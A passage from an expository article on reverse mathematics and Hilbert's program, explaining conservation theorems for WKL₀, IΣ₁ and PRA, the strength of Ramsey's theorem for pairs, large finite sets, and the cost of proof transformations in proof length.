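Every infinite subtree therefore contains an infinite subtree that settles φ for all numbers up to b. This is an acceptable requirement, so one of the trees used to construct G meets it. Let A be the set of numbers a up to b for which φ(a, G) is true. A number a up to b is in A exactly when, for some length, every sequence of that length in that tree has an initial segment that confirms φ for a. This condition is Σ⁰₁ and doesn't involve G, so A already belongs to S.

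Suppose that φ(0, G) is true and that φ(n, G) always implies φ(n + 1, G). The set containing all members of A and all numbers greater than b is in S. It contains 0, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. By induction in the original model it contains every number, including b, so φ(b, G) is true. The same argument works for every b, so Σ⁰₁ induction holds for statements about G.

### Repeating the construction for every tree

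To get a model of RCA₀, we must also add every set computable from G and the sets in S. Each added set X has both a Σ⁰₁ definition and a Π⁰₁ definition in terms of G and the sets in S. In a Σ⁰₁ formula, we can replace "n is in X" with the Σ⁰₁ definition and "n is not in X" with the negation of the Π⁰₁ definition, which is equivalent to a Σ⁰₁ formula. So every Σ⁰₁ statement about the added sets is equivalent to one about G and the sets in S, for which we already have induction. The enlarged model satisfies RCA₀ and contains a path through T.

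It also contains new trees, some of which may have no path in the model. We therefore repeat the construction infinitely many times, following a schedule that deals with every tree sooner or later. Tanaka numbers the steps by pairs (n, m), using the code

$$(n,m)=\frac{(n+m)(n+m+1)}{2}+n$$

At step (n, m), we add a path through the mth infinite tree of model n. The code of (n, m) is at least n, so that tree is already available.

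Finally, we combine the sets from all the models. Any infinite tree in the combined model appeared at some step, and we added a path through it at a later one. A formula has only finitely many set parameters, which all appear by some step, so Σ⁰₁ induction still holds. The combined model satisfies WKL₀ and has the same numbers as the original, which proves Harrington's theorem.

Freund and Uftring also prove that every function in the final model stays below some function in the original model, even though the new sets may not be computable. This helps explain why WKL₀ has no new finitary consequences. Suppose we compute a function f from G, and one of the trees used to construct G guarantees that f has a value for every m. For a given m, only finitely many sequences in that tree do not yet determine f(m), because otherwise they would form an infinite subtree whose generic paths gave f(m)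 no value. Within the original model, we can therefore search for a level where every sequence determines f(m), and compute a bound on f(m) from the finitely many sequences at that level.

Harrington did not publish his proof, but Simpson included it in his book. Zygmunt Ratajczyk proved the theorem independently in the 1980s. Later results extended it to some sentences that assert the existence of sets. In 2002 Simpson, Tanaka and Takeshi Yamazaki proved that WKL₀ is conservative over RCA₀ for sentences of the form "for every set X there is exactly one set Y such that θ(X, Y)", where θ has no set quantifiers.

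### From sets to numbers

The second theorem in the table is that IΣ₁ proves every sentence about numbers that RCA₀ proves. Its proof has the same structure as Harrington's but needs no generic path.

We start with a model of IΣ₁ in which a sentence σ about numbers is false. The model contains numbers but no sets. Whenever a Σ₁ formula and a Π₁ formula hold for exactly the same numbers, we add the set of those numbers. If the model's numbers are the ordinary natural numbers, the added sets form REC, the collection of computable sets.

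We can again replace each new set in a Σ⁰₁ formula with its definitions. The result is equivalent to a Σ₁ formula about numbers alone, so induction holds for it. The same replacement shows that recursive comprehension holds, so the new model satisfies RCA₀. Since we added no numbers, σ is still false in this model, and therefore RCA₀ does not prove σ.

### Turning induction into primitive recursion

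IΣ₁ allows induction for statements that begin with "there is a y", while PRA requires every statement used in an induction to be checkable by a finite computation. Parsons's theorem says that this difference does not matter for Π⁰₂ sentences. A simple example is the following:

> For every x there is a positive number y that is divisible by every number from 1 to x.

We prove this in IΣ₁ by induction on x. When x is 0, we can take y = 1. If y works for x, then y · (x + 1) works for x + 1. The induction uses the statement "there is a suitable y", so the proof as it stands does not work in PRA.

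But the proof also contains instructions for finding y: start with 1, and at each step multiply by the next number. These instructions define a function h by primitive recursion:

$$h(0)=1,\qquad h(x+1)=h(x)\cdot(x+1)$$

The function h is the factorial function, whose values for x = 0 to 5 are 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120. PRA can prove by induction that h(x) is positive and divisible by every number from 1 to x, because a finite computation can check this for any given x. So a suitable y exists for every x. The function comes from this particular proof and need not give the smallest y. For x = 6, it gives 720, although 60 also works.

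In a longer proof, an induction may be only one step towards a different conclusion, so the function may be harder to find. Ferreira (2003) handles the general case in *A simple proof of Parsons' theorem*, using a theorem from Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis. In its simplest form, Herbrand's theorem is that if PRA proves, for every u, that some number has a property checkable by a finite computation, then PRA can define a primitive recursive function that finds such a number from u.

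Suppose IΣ₁ proves that for every u there is a v such that θ(u, v). The proof uses only finitely many inductions, which Ferreira combines into one, for a statement of the form "there is a y such that ψ(x, y)". PRA can then prove that for each u, either there is a suitable v or this induction fails. For the induction to fail, the following would all have to be true:

- The first case holds: there is a number r such that ψ(0, r).
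- Each case leads to the next: whenever ψ(x, y) holds, there is a number q such that ψ(x + 1, q).
- Some later case fails: there is a number s such that ψ(s, w) is false for every w.

In the simplest situation, Herbrand's theorem lets us compute r and s from u, and q from u, x and y, by primitive recursive functions. We can then define another function:

$$h(0)=r,\qquad h(x+1)=q(x,h(x))$$

By induction in PRA, ψ(x, h(x)) holds for every x. In particular, ψ(s, h(s)) holds, which contradicts the assumption that ψ(s, w) is false for every w. PRA therefore proves that the induction does not fail, so a suitable v exists. Herbrand's theorem then gives a primitive recursive function that computes v from u.

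In general, Herbrand's theorem gives a finite list of possible failures, and the later ones may depend on the earlier ones. Ferreira rules them out one by one, starting with the last.

### What PRA still cannot prove

Parsons's theorem does not make IΣ₁ and PRA equivalent, because PRA does not prove Σ₁ induction. The proof uses the Ackermann–Péter function π(i, x). In a nonstandard model of PRA with a nonstandard number c, the numbers less than π(k, c) for some standard k form a smaller collection. Every primitive recursive function is bounded by some row π(k, ·) with k standard, so the collection is closed under these functions and is therefore a model of PRA.

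In this model, the statement "there is a z such that π(i, c) = z" is true for every ordinary number i. It is false for every nonstandard i, because z would have to be at least as large as π(k, c) for every ordinary k. So the statement is true for 0, and it is true for i + 1 whenever it is true for i, but it is not true for every i. Tanaka's *Logic and Foundations II* (2024) gives this argument with a closely related sequence of functions.

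The conservation theorems also show that WKL₀ does not prove the sentence "for every x there is a y such that π(x, x) = y", even though it can prove the existence of non-computable paths through trees. The sentence is Π⁰₂, since a finite computation can check whether π(x, x) = y for given x and y. If WKL₀ proved it, a primitive recursive function would compute y from x. But the only possible function is π(x, x), which is computable but not primitive recursive.

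### Friedman's theorem by cutting off a model

Friedman's theorem can also be proved directly, without going through RCA₀ and IΣ₁. Tanaka's 2024 lectures give one such proof, which uses an idea from Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris. The proof removes numbers from a model instead of adding sets to it.

Suppose PRA does not prove "for every y there is a z such that θ(y, z)". Then PRA has a countable model containing a number c for which no z works. We can choose the model so that it also contains a number d larger than anything primitive recursive functions can produce from c. We cut the model off somewhere between c and d and keep the numbers below the cut. Numbers in the original model can code finite sets, and the parts of these sets below the cut are the sets of the new model. Such a set can have members arbitrarily close to the cut, in which case it is infinite in the new model.

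This makes it easy to find paths. Suppose a 0–1 tree is infinite in the new model. It is part of a larger tree coded by a single number in the original model, and the larger tree has sequences of every length below the cut. The larger tree must also have a sequence of length above the cut. Otherwise, the cut would be definable in the original model as the set of lengths of sequences in the larger tree, and induction would fail in that model. The part of this long sequence below the cut is an infinite path in the new model.

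For Σ⁰₁ induction to hold, the cut must be chosen so that whenever a coded set has fewer members than some number below the cut, its members below the cut have an upper bound that is also below the cut. Such a cut exists because c and d are far enough apart. The new model then satisfies WKL₀ and contains c but still no suitable z, so WKL₀ does not prove the sentence either.

### Why a finitary reduction needs a transformation of proofs

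These model-theoretic arguments show that if WKL₀ proves a Π⁰₂ sentence, PRA proves it too. But they use Gödel's completeness theorem and infinite models with nonstandard numbers. A finitist has no reason to trust such arguments, so they can't justify WKL₀ in Hilbert's sense. They also give no way to find the PRA proof except to search through all the proofs in PRA.

By the conservation theorem, for every proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence in WKL₀, there is a proof of the same sentence in PRA. Proofs are finite objects, so we can code them as numbers, and the theorem itself then becomes a Π⁰₂ sentence. To prove it in PRA, one needs a primitive recursive function that converts each such WKL₀ proof into a PRA proof of the same sentence.

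Wilfried Sieg described such a function in 1985. He used methods that go back to Gerhard Gentzen, who had analysed formal proofs by rewriting them in a standard form. Sieg's function f turns any WKL₀ proof p of a Π⁰₂ sentence into a PRA proof f(p) of the same sentence. Simpson notes that PRA itself proves that the reduction works, and that one could also have derived this from the work of Parsons and Harrington.

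A finitist can therefore take a WKL₀ proof, apply f and check the resulting PRA proof line by line, without having to believe that any infinite set exists. The PRA proof may be far longer than the original. Because f would also turn a WKL₀ proof of 0 = 1 into a PRA proof of 0 = 1, PRA proves that if PRA is consistent, so is WKL₀.

Ferreira's proof of Parsons's theorem can also be made finitary. His version uses models to prove Herbrand's theorem, but other proofs of Herbrand's theorem show how to compute, from a PRA proof that a suitable number exists, a function that finds the number and a PRA proof that the function works. Using one of these proofs instead turns each step of Ferreira's argument into a computation on proofs.

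### Other ways to eliminate weak König's lemma

Harrington's theorem also has finitary proofs. Jeremy Avigad's method uses forcing without models. It replaces statements about a generic path with statements about the trees that guarantee them. RCA₀ can express the new statements, so a proof in WKL₀ becomes a proof in RCA₀. *Formalizing forcing* (Buchholtz 2011) reviews Avigad's method.

Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Harrington's Conservation Theorem Redone*, avoid forcing. They begin by restating weak König's lemma as a principle about bounds. If for every set X there is a number x such that F(X, x), where F has only bounded quantifiers, then there is a single number w such that for every X, F(X, x) holds for some x ≤ w.

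The next step is cut elimination, a standard procedure that removes complicated intermediate lemmas from the proof. If the final theorem has the form "for every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers, the remaining proof contains no set quantifiers. Everything before the first use of the principle about bounds is a proof in a weak form of RCA₀, and Ferreira and Ferreira show that each step of such a proof preserves the existence of a common bound.

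For example, suppose the proof shows that a number x exists, and then uses x to show that a number y exists. If x is at most v, it has only finitely many possible values. Each value gives a bound on y, and the largest of these bounds works for all of them. So RCA₀ could already prove that there is a common bound, and this use of weak König's lemma was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every use of the lemma. Brugger (2010), in *Proof-theoretic aspects of weak König's lemma*, works through this proof and combines it with Parsons's theorem to get the result for PRA.

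Dinis and Ferreira, in *Interpreting weak König's lemma in theories of nonstandard arithmetic*, instead translate WKL₀ into a theory that distinguishes standard from nonstandard numbers. The numbers of WKL₀ become the standard numbers, and its sets become functions with values 0 and 1. If a tree has a sequence of every standard length, an axiom of the theory gives a function that stays in the tree at every standard length. This function is the path that weak König's lemma requires. This resembles the argument with the cut, but here it is part of a formal translation. They can then recover Friedman's theorem by extracting witnesses from proofs in the nonstandard theory.

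They extract these witnesses with a functional interpretation, which Gödel introduced for arithmetic. It replaces a statement such as "for every x there is a y" with a function that finds y from x, and it uses functions of functions for more complicated statements. Dinis and Ferreira credit Kohlenbach with the first proof of Friedman's theorem by this method. The method can often handle weak König's lemma even though there may be no computable path. Every path consists of 0s and 1s, so a bound on its digits is known in advance, and that bound is often enough for the rest of the proof.

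Kohlenbach also uses such methods to get new information from existing proofs. A proof of a Π⁰₂ theorem in a system that reduces effectively to PRA yields a primitive recursive algorithm. In *Foundational and Mathematical Uses of Higher Types* (Kohlenbach 1999), he points out that such algorithms and bounds are usually too complex to be mathematically useful, so he also studies systems weaker than PRA, including some whose proofs yield polynomial bounds. He has found that large classes of lemmas, including some with highly non-constructive proofs, add nothing to the growth of the extracted bounds, so they can be treated as axioms without analysing their proofs.

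## Measuring how much mathematics can be reduced

WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, so every theorem that WKL₀ proves is finitistically reducible. We can measure the extent of the partial realization by checking which theorems in each branch of mathematics can be proved in WKL₀ or another conservative system.

### What WKL₀ proves

Several of the theorems concern Banach spaces. A Banach space is a space of vectors with a notion of length in which every Cauchy sequence converges. It is separable if some sequence of vectors comes arbitrarily close to every vector, and second-order arithmetic can then code it. An example is the space of continuous functions on [0, 1]. Simpson lists the following theorems of WKL₀:

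- The Heine–Borel theorem, for closed and bounded sets in any finite number of dimensions.
- A continuous function on a closed and bounded rectangle is uniformly continuous, has a Riemann integral and attains a maximum.
- Peano's existence theorem, for systems of differential equations.
- The Hahn–Banach theorem for separable Banach spaces: a bounded linear function on part of the space extends to the whole space with the same bound.
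- Alaoglu's theorem, a compactness theorem for bounded linear functions on such a space.
- Every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal.
- Every countable field has an algebraic closure, a smallest extension in which all polynomial equations have solutions, and any two such closures have the same structure.
- Every countable formally real field has a real closure, which is related to it as the real algebraic numbers are to the rational numbers.

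Each of these is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀. So is Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that every consistent set of sentences has a model.

WKL₀ can also develop contour integration, which integrates a function of a complex variable along a curve. Number theorists use it to prove theorems about whole numbers, though they have often looked for "elementary" proofs that avoid it. Simpson points out that any Π⁰₂ sentence proved by contour integration is also provable in PRA, by conservation. Dirichlet's theorem is such a sentence. It states that if a and m have no common factor, then for every n there is a prime larger than n that leaves the same remainder as a when divided by m.

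### Adding the Baire category theorem

Two well-known theorems about separable Banach spaces seemed to need more than WKL₀. By the open mapping theorem, a continuous linear map from one such space onto another sends open sets to open sets. By the closed graph theorem, a linear map f between such spaces is continuous if y = f(x) whenever xₙ converges to x and f(xₙ) converges to y. The usual proofs of both theorems rely on the Baire category theorem, which gives a point that satisfies infinitely many conditions at once.

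In 1986 Simpson and his student Douglas Brown announced a system, WKL₀⁺, that includes a strong form of this theorem for 0–1 sequences. A collection of finite 0–1 sequences is dense if every finite 0–1 sequence has an extension in it. Under the new axiom scheme, if an arithmetical formula defines a list of dense collections D₀, D₁, D₂, …, then some infinite 0–1 sequence has an initial segment in each of them.

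For example, let Dₙ be the set of finite sequences such that, for some i, program n does not output digit i of the sequence when its input is i. (It may output something else or never stop.) Dₙ is dense, because we can extend any finite sequence by a digit that program n does not output at that place. If an infinite sequence has an initial segment in every Dₙ, it differs from the output of every program, so it is not computable.

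WKL₀⁺ is weaker than ACA₀, which proves the new axioms. Brown and Simpson used forcing, as Harrington had for WKL₀, to show that WKL₀⁺ is conservative over RCA₀ for sentences of the form "for every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers. Parsons's theorem then implies that WKL₀⁺ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, and PRA can prove this conservation result. Since WKL₀⁺ proves the open mapping and closed graph theorems, both are finitistically reducible.

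### Simpson's estimate

Simpson considered the objection that his method was patchwork, since it justifies infinitary theorems one at a time. He replied that many branches of mathematics each depend on a few existence theorems, and that once WKL₀ proves these, the rest of the branch follows routinely. He thought this was true of most "applicable" or "concrete" branches. He estimated that "at least 85% of existing mathematics" could be developed in WKL₀, WKL₀⁺ or stronger systems that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences.

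Simpson's percentage was an informal estimate. He did not count anything or draw a sample, and he did not say whether it referred to theorems, publications or branches of mathematics. The estimate also covers stronger systems that he did not specify, so nobody can check it against a fixed list of axioms.

Later work gives it some indirect support. According to *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, logicians have studied thousands of theorems, and most need only very weak axioms. But "very weak" can include ACA₀, whose characteristic theorems are not reducible. Logicians also choose theorems that look interesting to them and can be stated in second-order arithmetic, so even an exact count would not show what proportion of all mathematics is reducible.

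### What stays outside

A theorem that implies arithmetical comprehension over RCA₀ is not reducible, because ACA₀ contains Peano arithmetic and so proves that PRA is consistent. This excludes:

- the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the monotone convergence theorem and the Ascoli lemma
- König's lemma for all finitely branching trees, including those with no given bound on the entries
- the existence of maximal ideals in countable commutative rings
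- Ramsey's theorem for triples
- Hindman's theorem, which states that however we colour the natural numbers with finitely many colours, there is an infinite set for which all sums of finitely many different members have the same colour. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Π⁰₄ conservation of a Carlson-Simpson lemma for 1-variable words*, discuss its strength.

Theorems that need ATR₀ or Π¹₁-CA₀ are irreducible for the same reason.

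Ramsey's theorem for triples is a surprising member of this list, since its statement doesn't involve computation or definability. A suitable colouring shows why it belongs. Given numbers x < y < z, we colour the triple blue if some program numbered below x, run with its own number as input, stops after more than y steps but no more than z, and red otherwise. Ramsey's theorem then gives an infinite set H whose triples all have the same colour.

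That colour can't be blue. Let x be a member of H, and let y₀ < y₁ < y₂ < … be the larger members. If all the triples {x, yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁} were blue, a different program below x would have to stop in each interval between consecutive yᵢ, which is impossible because there are infinitely many intervals but only x programs.

So every triple from H is red. To find out whether program e stops, we choose a member x of H that is greater than e, let y be the next member, and run the program for y steps. If it has not stopped by then, it never will, because otherwise some triple {x, y, z} from H would be blue. H therefore computes the halting set K. The same argument works in RCA₀ for programs with access to a given set, which yields arithmetical comprehension.

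### Why Ramsey's theorem for pairs was harder to place

This argument does not rule out reducing Ramsey's theorem for pairs, because the theorem does not imply arithmetical comprehension. But the theorem might still have been irreducible, because it implies some induction that RCA₀ lacks.

The infinite pigeonhole principle states that if we colour the natural numbers with k colours, we use some colour infinitely often. To derive it from Ramsey's theorem, we colour a pair of numbers red if the two numbers have the same colour and blue otherwise. The theorem gives an infinite set H whose pairs are all red or all blue. They cannot all be blue, because then k + 1 members of H would need k + 1 different colours. So they are all red, and all members of H have the same colour.

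RCA₀ does not prove the pigeonhole principle for every k. Suppose we use each colour only finitely often. Then each colour has a last occurrence, and to get a contradiction we need a number larger than all k of these last occurrences. This step requires the Σ⁰₂ bounding principle, BΣ⁰₂:

$$\forall x<a\,\exists y\,\varphi(x,y)\;\rightarrow\;\exists b\,\forall x<a\,\exists y<b\,\varphi(x,y)$$

Here φ has the form "there is a u such that, for every v, …", followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. Under the principle, if each x below a has a suitable y, then some b bounds a suitable y for every such x. In 1987 Jeffry Hirst proved that, over RCA₀, this is equivalent to the pigeonhole principle. *Ramsey Theory and Bounding in Arithmetic* (Cholak, 2026) gives another equivalent statement, that the union of finitely many finite sets is finite if a program can list the members of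 each set.

A theorem that requires BΣ⁰₂ can still be reducible, because adding BΣ⁰₂ to RCA₀ proves no new Π⁰₃ sentences. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …", where a finite computation can check the rest, and they include all Π⁰₂ sentences. Full induction for Σ⁰₂ formulas, IΣ⁰₂, is only slightly stronger than BΣ⁰₂, but it proves that the Ackermann–Péter function always has a value and that PRA is consistent.

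Simpson's boundary therefore runs between BΣ⁰₂ and IΣ⁰₂, which for many years were also the known bounds on the arithmetical consequences of Ramsey's theorem for pairs. Hirst had shown that the theorem implies BΣ⁰₂. Peter Cholak, Carl Jockusch and Theodore Slaman showed that adding it to IΣ⁰₂ gives no new arithmetical consequences. Chi Tat Chong, Slaman and Yue Yang later proved that the theorem does not imply IΣ⁰₂, but this left open whether it had some other consequence that PRA does not prove.

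In 2016 Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama proved that WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is conservative over RCA₀ for Π⁰₃ sentences, including those preceded by "for every set X". The combined system is therefore conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, so this case of Ramsey's theorem is finitistically reducible.

The result has a use in computer science, where Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced a method of proving that a program always stops. The method is to find finitely many relations, none with an infinite descending sequence, such that at least one holds between any two states of a run. If some run were infinite, we could colour each pair of states by one of the relations that holds between them. Ramsey's theorem would then give an infinite sequence of states descending in a single relation, which is impossible. By Patey and Yokoyama's theorem, if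 WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs proves that a program stops on every input, some primitive recursive function bounds its running time.

The theorem also covers any fixed number of colours. With three colours, we can first treat blue and green as the same colour and then, if necessary, apply the theorem again to separate them. But RCA₀ lacks the induction needed to turn this into one proof for every number of colours. *The strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colors* (Slaman and Yokoyama, 2017) shows that the statement for all numbers of colours has the same arithmetical consequences as BΣ⁰₃, the bounding principle for formulas with one more quantifier. BΣ⁰₃ implies IΣ⁰₂, so this statement is not finitistically reducible, although it does not imply ACA₀.

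### Large finite sets

Patey and Yokoyama's proof replaces infinite sets with finite sets that are large compared with their own smallest member. The ordinary finite version of Ramsey's theorem guarantees only a single-coloured set of a fixed size. For example, if we colour every pair of six numbers red or blue, we can find three of the numbers whose pairs all have the same colour.

Jussi Ketonen and Robert Solovay introduced the definition. We consider only sets whose members are all at least 3:

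- A finite set is ω-large if, when we remove its smallest member m, at least m members remain.
- A finite set is ω²-large if, when we remove its smallest member m, the rest contains m ω-large sets, one after another.
- In general, a finite set is ωⁿ⁺¹-large if, when we remove its smallest member m, the rest contains m ωⁿ-large sets, one after another.

The set {3, 4, 5, 6} is ω-large, because three members remain when we remove 3. The set {3, …, 38} is ω²-large. When we remove 3, we can divide the rest into three ω-large sets:

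| Set | Smallest member | Members left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| {4, …, 8} | 4 | 4 |
| {9, …, 18} | 9 | 9 |
| {19, …, 38} | 19 | 19 |

No shorter interval that starts at 3 is ω²-large. More generally, the shortest ω²-large interval that starts at a ends at 2ᵃ(a + 2) − 2.

To find an ω³-large interval that starts at 3, we need three consecutive ω²-large intervals after 3. The first is {4, …, 94}. The second starts at 95 and ends at 2⁹⁵ · 97 − 2, a number with 31 digits. The third ends at a number with more than 10³⁰ digits. For each fixed n, the function that takes a to the end of the shortest ωⁿ-large interval starting at a is primitive recursive, and RCA₀ proves that every infinite set has an ωⁿ-large finite subset, but it can't prove this for all n in a single statement. Similarly, RCA₀ proves that each row of the Ackermann–Péter function is total, but can't prove this for all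 rows in a single statement.

### From largeness to conservation

The central step in Patey and Yokoyama's proof is a finite version of Ramsey's theorem. For every k there is an n such that, if we colour each pair of elements of an ωⁿ-large set red or blue, some ωᵏ-large subset has all its pairs the same colour. Ketonen and Solovay had already proved this for k = 1, where n = 6 is enough. Le Houérou and Patey (2026) report in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* that n = 2k + 3 is enough if the set's smallest member is at least 17.

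We can now use this to cut off a model, as in the direct proof of Friedman's theorem. Suppose PRA does not prove the sentence "for every y there is a z such that θ(y, z)". By Parsons's theorem, IΣ₁ does not prove it either, so IΣ₁ has a countable nonstandard model containing a number c such that no z satisfies θ(c, z). We want to cut off this model above c so that Ramsey's theorem holds below the cut.

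To do this, we need a finite set that remains large however many times we apply Ramsey's theorem to it. Call a set 0-dense if it is ω-large. Call it (m + 1)-dense if it meets two conditions:

- For every red–blue colouring of its pairs, it has an m-dense subset whose pairs all have the same colour.
- If we divide it into consecutive pieces, and the number of pieces is at most its smallest member, then one of the pieces is m-dense.

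Applying the finite version of Ramsey's theorem m times gives an n such that every ωⁿ-large set is m-dense. So for each standard number m, the model contains an m-dense set whose members are all greater than c. It must also contain a d-dense set whose members are also all greater than c for some nonstandard d, because otherwise "there is an m-dense set above c" would be true exactly for the standard numbers m, and Σ₁ induction would fail.

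We start with this d-dense set. The model is countable, so we can list all its colourings of pairs and deal with them one at a time. At each step we pass to a subset whose pairs all have the same colour, and d goes down by 1. We can always continue, because a nonstandard number is still nonstandard after we subtract any standard number from it. Between these steps, we use the condition about pieces to ensure that Σ⁰₁ induction will hold.

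The smallest members of these subsets increase, and we cut off the model just above all of them. Each subset has members arbitrarily close to the cut, so it is infinite in the new model. Every colouring in the new model therefore has an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. The new model also satisfies WKL₀, for the same reason as in Friedman's theorem. It still contains c but no suitable z. So WKL₀ plus Ramsey's theorem for pairs does not prove the sentence.

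Leszek Kołodziejczyk, Tin Lok Wong and Yokoyama later supplied the transformation of proofs that a finitist needs. It lengthens proofs only moderately.

### The remaining arithmetical consequences

Patey and Yokoyama's theorem settled whether Ramsey's theorem for pairs is finitistically reducible, but left open which arithmetical sentences with more quantifiers Ramsey's theorem for pairs proves. The natural conjecture was that it proves only those that follow from RCA₀ and BΣ⁰₂.

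Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama (2024), in *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, confirmed this for Π⁰₄ sentences, which have the form "for every p there is an x such that for every y there is a z …". If RCA₀ and BΣ⁰₂ together do not prove such a sentence, some model of both has a counterexample p, meaning that for every x there is a y for which no z satisfies the condition. Cutting off the model could destroy the counterexample, because the y for some x might lie above the cut.

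They therefore changed the definition of largeness to require that the ωⁿ-large sets that make up an ωⁿ⁺¹-large set be far enough apart. For every x below the end of one set, there must be a suitable y before the beginning of the next. BΣ⁰₂ guarantees that such sets exist, since it gives a common bound on y for all these x.

As first published in the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, the paper derived the finite version of Ramsey's theorem from two simpler principles, but its proof for one of them, about ascending and descending sequences in linear orders, was wrong. In a corrigendum, Le Houérou and colleagues proved the finite version directly, with different bounds, so the main theorem still holds.

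The remaining gap was small, because Marta Fiori-Carones, Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama had shown that conservation for sentences with one more quantifier would imply conservation for all arithmetical sentences. *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness* (2024) proved the full result using extra axioms, which state that certain orderings have no infinite descending sequences. In January 2026, Ikari and Yokoyama's *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic* still called it a central open question whether the result holds without these axioms.

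Hank Yu-Shiang Hwang solved it later that year. Patey (2026) reports in *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem* that Hwang proved Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is conservative over RCA₀ plus BΣ⁰₂ for every sentence of the form "for every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers. Together with Hirst's result, this shows that the theorem has the same arithmetical consequences as RCA₀ plus BΣ⁰₂.

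Patey proves the same for a related theorem, the tree theorem for singletons. It says that if every finite 0–1 sequence is given one of finitely many colours, then some single-coloured set of these sequences branches in the same way as the full tree. Its arithmetical consequences had also long been an open question. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a central lemma of the proof.

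The tree theorem for pairs concerns colourings of pairs of sequences where one extends the other, and it includes Ramsey's theorem for pairs as a special case. Le Houérou and Patey's work on the Carlson–Simpson lemma shows that the two-colour version of the tree theorem is conservative over RCA₀ plus BΣ⁰₂ for Π⁰₄ sentences, so it is finitistically reducible. Patey's question of whether conservation holds for all arithmetical sentences is still open.

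### Starting from a stronger base

Another way to reduce more mathematics is to start with more than finitary reasoning. At the 1985 symposium where Simpson presented his results, Solomon Feferman described his own project as a "relativized" form of Hilbert's program. In such a program, one chooses a base one is willing to trust and asks which stronger systems are conservative over it.

Peano arithmetic is one possible base, because it proves every arithmetical sentence that ACA₀ proves. Any model of Peano arithmetic becomes a model of ACA₀ when we add every set that an arithmetical formula defines in it. The numbers stay the same, so the same arithmetical sentences are true in both models. The Ascoli lemma, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and Ramsey's theorem for triples are therefore all reducible to this base.

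Feferman's preferred base was predicative analysis, which includes the set of all natural numbers as a completed whole but severely restricts definitions that refer to all sets of natural numbers. Sets must be built in stages, each from what is already available. Friedman, Kenneth McAloon and Simpson showed in 1982 that ATR₀ is conservative over one of Feferman's predicative systems for sentences of the form "for every set X, θ(X)", with θ arithmetical.

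| Trusted base | Stronger system that reduces to it | Example of a theorem gained |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | WKL₀ | Heine–Borel theorem |
| Peano arithmetic | ACA₀ | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
| Predicative analysis | ATR₀ | Of any two countable well-orderings, one is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other |

Simpson denied that such reductions contribute to Hilbert's program, although he considered them ingenious and scientifically valuable. Hilbert aimed to reduce mathematics to finitary reasoning, which Simpson considered special because its statements have a clear meaning in the physical world and no science can do without it. Critics can dismiss any other kind of mathematics as a mental game, and he thought predicativists had never tried to answer this criticism. He made the same objection to programs based on intuitionism, on Gödel's functions of higher type and on Gentzen's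 use of ordinals.

Simpson's argument is convincing as an account of what Hilbert wanted, since a reduction to Peano arithmetic will not reassure a critic who doubts that the natural numbers form a completed whole. But the argument does not make the relativized results less informative. They show that someone who already accepts Peano arithmetic takes on no further risk by using ACA₀ to prove theorems about numbers.

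## Counting the cost in length of proof

If WKL₀ proves a Π⁰₂ sentence, then so does PRA, but the conservation theorem by itself gives no bound on the length of the PRA proof. If that proof has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), nobody can write it down and no computer can check it, so provability in PRA may mean little in practice. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) describes a branch of logic that studies whether a theorem has a feasible proof, and not only whether it has a proof.

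### Polynomial and super-exponential speed-up

The size of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The usual systems of logical rules give somewhat different sizes, but we can translate proofs between them with at most a polynomial increase, so the choice of rules hardly matters.

Suppose a system T is conservative over a weaker system S for some class of sentences. The increase in size when we move from T to S usually follows one of two patterns:

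- **Polynomial simulation.** A fast algorithm turns any T-proof of a sentence in the class into an S-proof of the same sentence. If the T-proof has n symbols, the S-proof has at most p(n), where p is a fixed polynomial such as n³.
- **Super-exponential speed-up,** also called non-elementary speed-up. No fixed number of exponentials, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, bounds the size of the shortest S-proof.

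In the second case the sizes grow like a tower of powers of 2:

$$\text{tower}(1)=2,\qquad \text{tower}(n+1)=2^{\text{tower}(n)}$$

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | tower(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 125 | 32 | a number with 19,729 digits |
| 6 | 216 | 64 | a number whose digits nobody could write out |

A polynomial increase can also be a nuisance, since cubic growth turns a proof of a million symbols into one of 10¹⁸, but some translations remain feasible.

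In *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020) observe that nearly all of the best-known conservation theorems fit one of these patterns. For example, ACA₀ has a super-exponential speed-up over Peano arithmetic.

### Removing weak König's lemma is cheap

In 1996 Jeremy Avigad proved that weak König's lemma adds at most a polynomial speed-up to RCA₀. Buchholtz states the result exactly and also covers WKL₀⁺, which extends WKL₀ with a strong Baire category theorem. There is a polynomial p such that any WKL₀⁺ proof with n symbols of a sentence "for every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers, can be converted into an RCA₀ proof with fewer than p(n) symbols.

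The increase is small because Avigad's translation keeps the structure of the original proof. Each line φ becomes the statement that φ is forced, or guaranteed by the trees. RCA₀ has short proofs that the rules of logic preserve this property. WKL₀ has only finitely many axioms, so the proofs that they are forced add a fixed length. RCA₀ also proves that the final sentence is true if it is forced.

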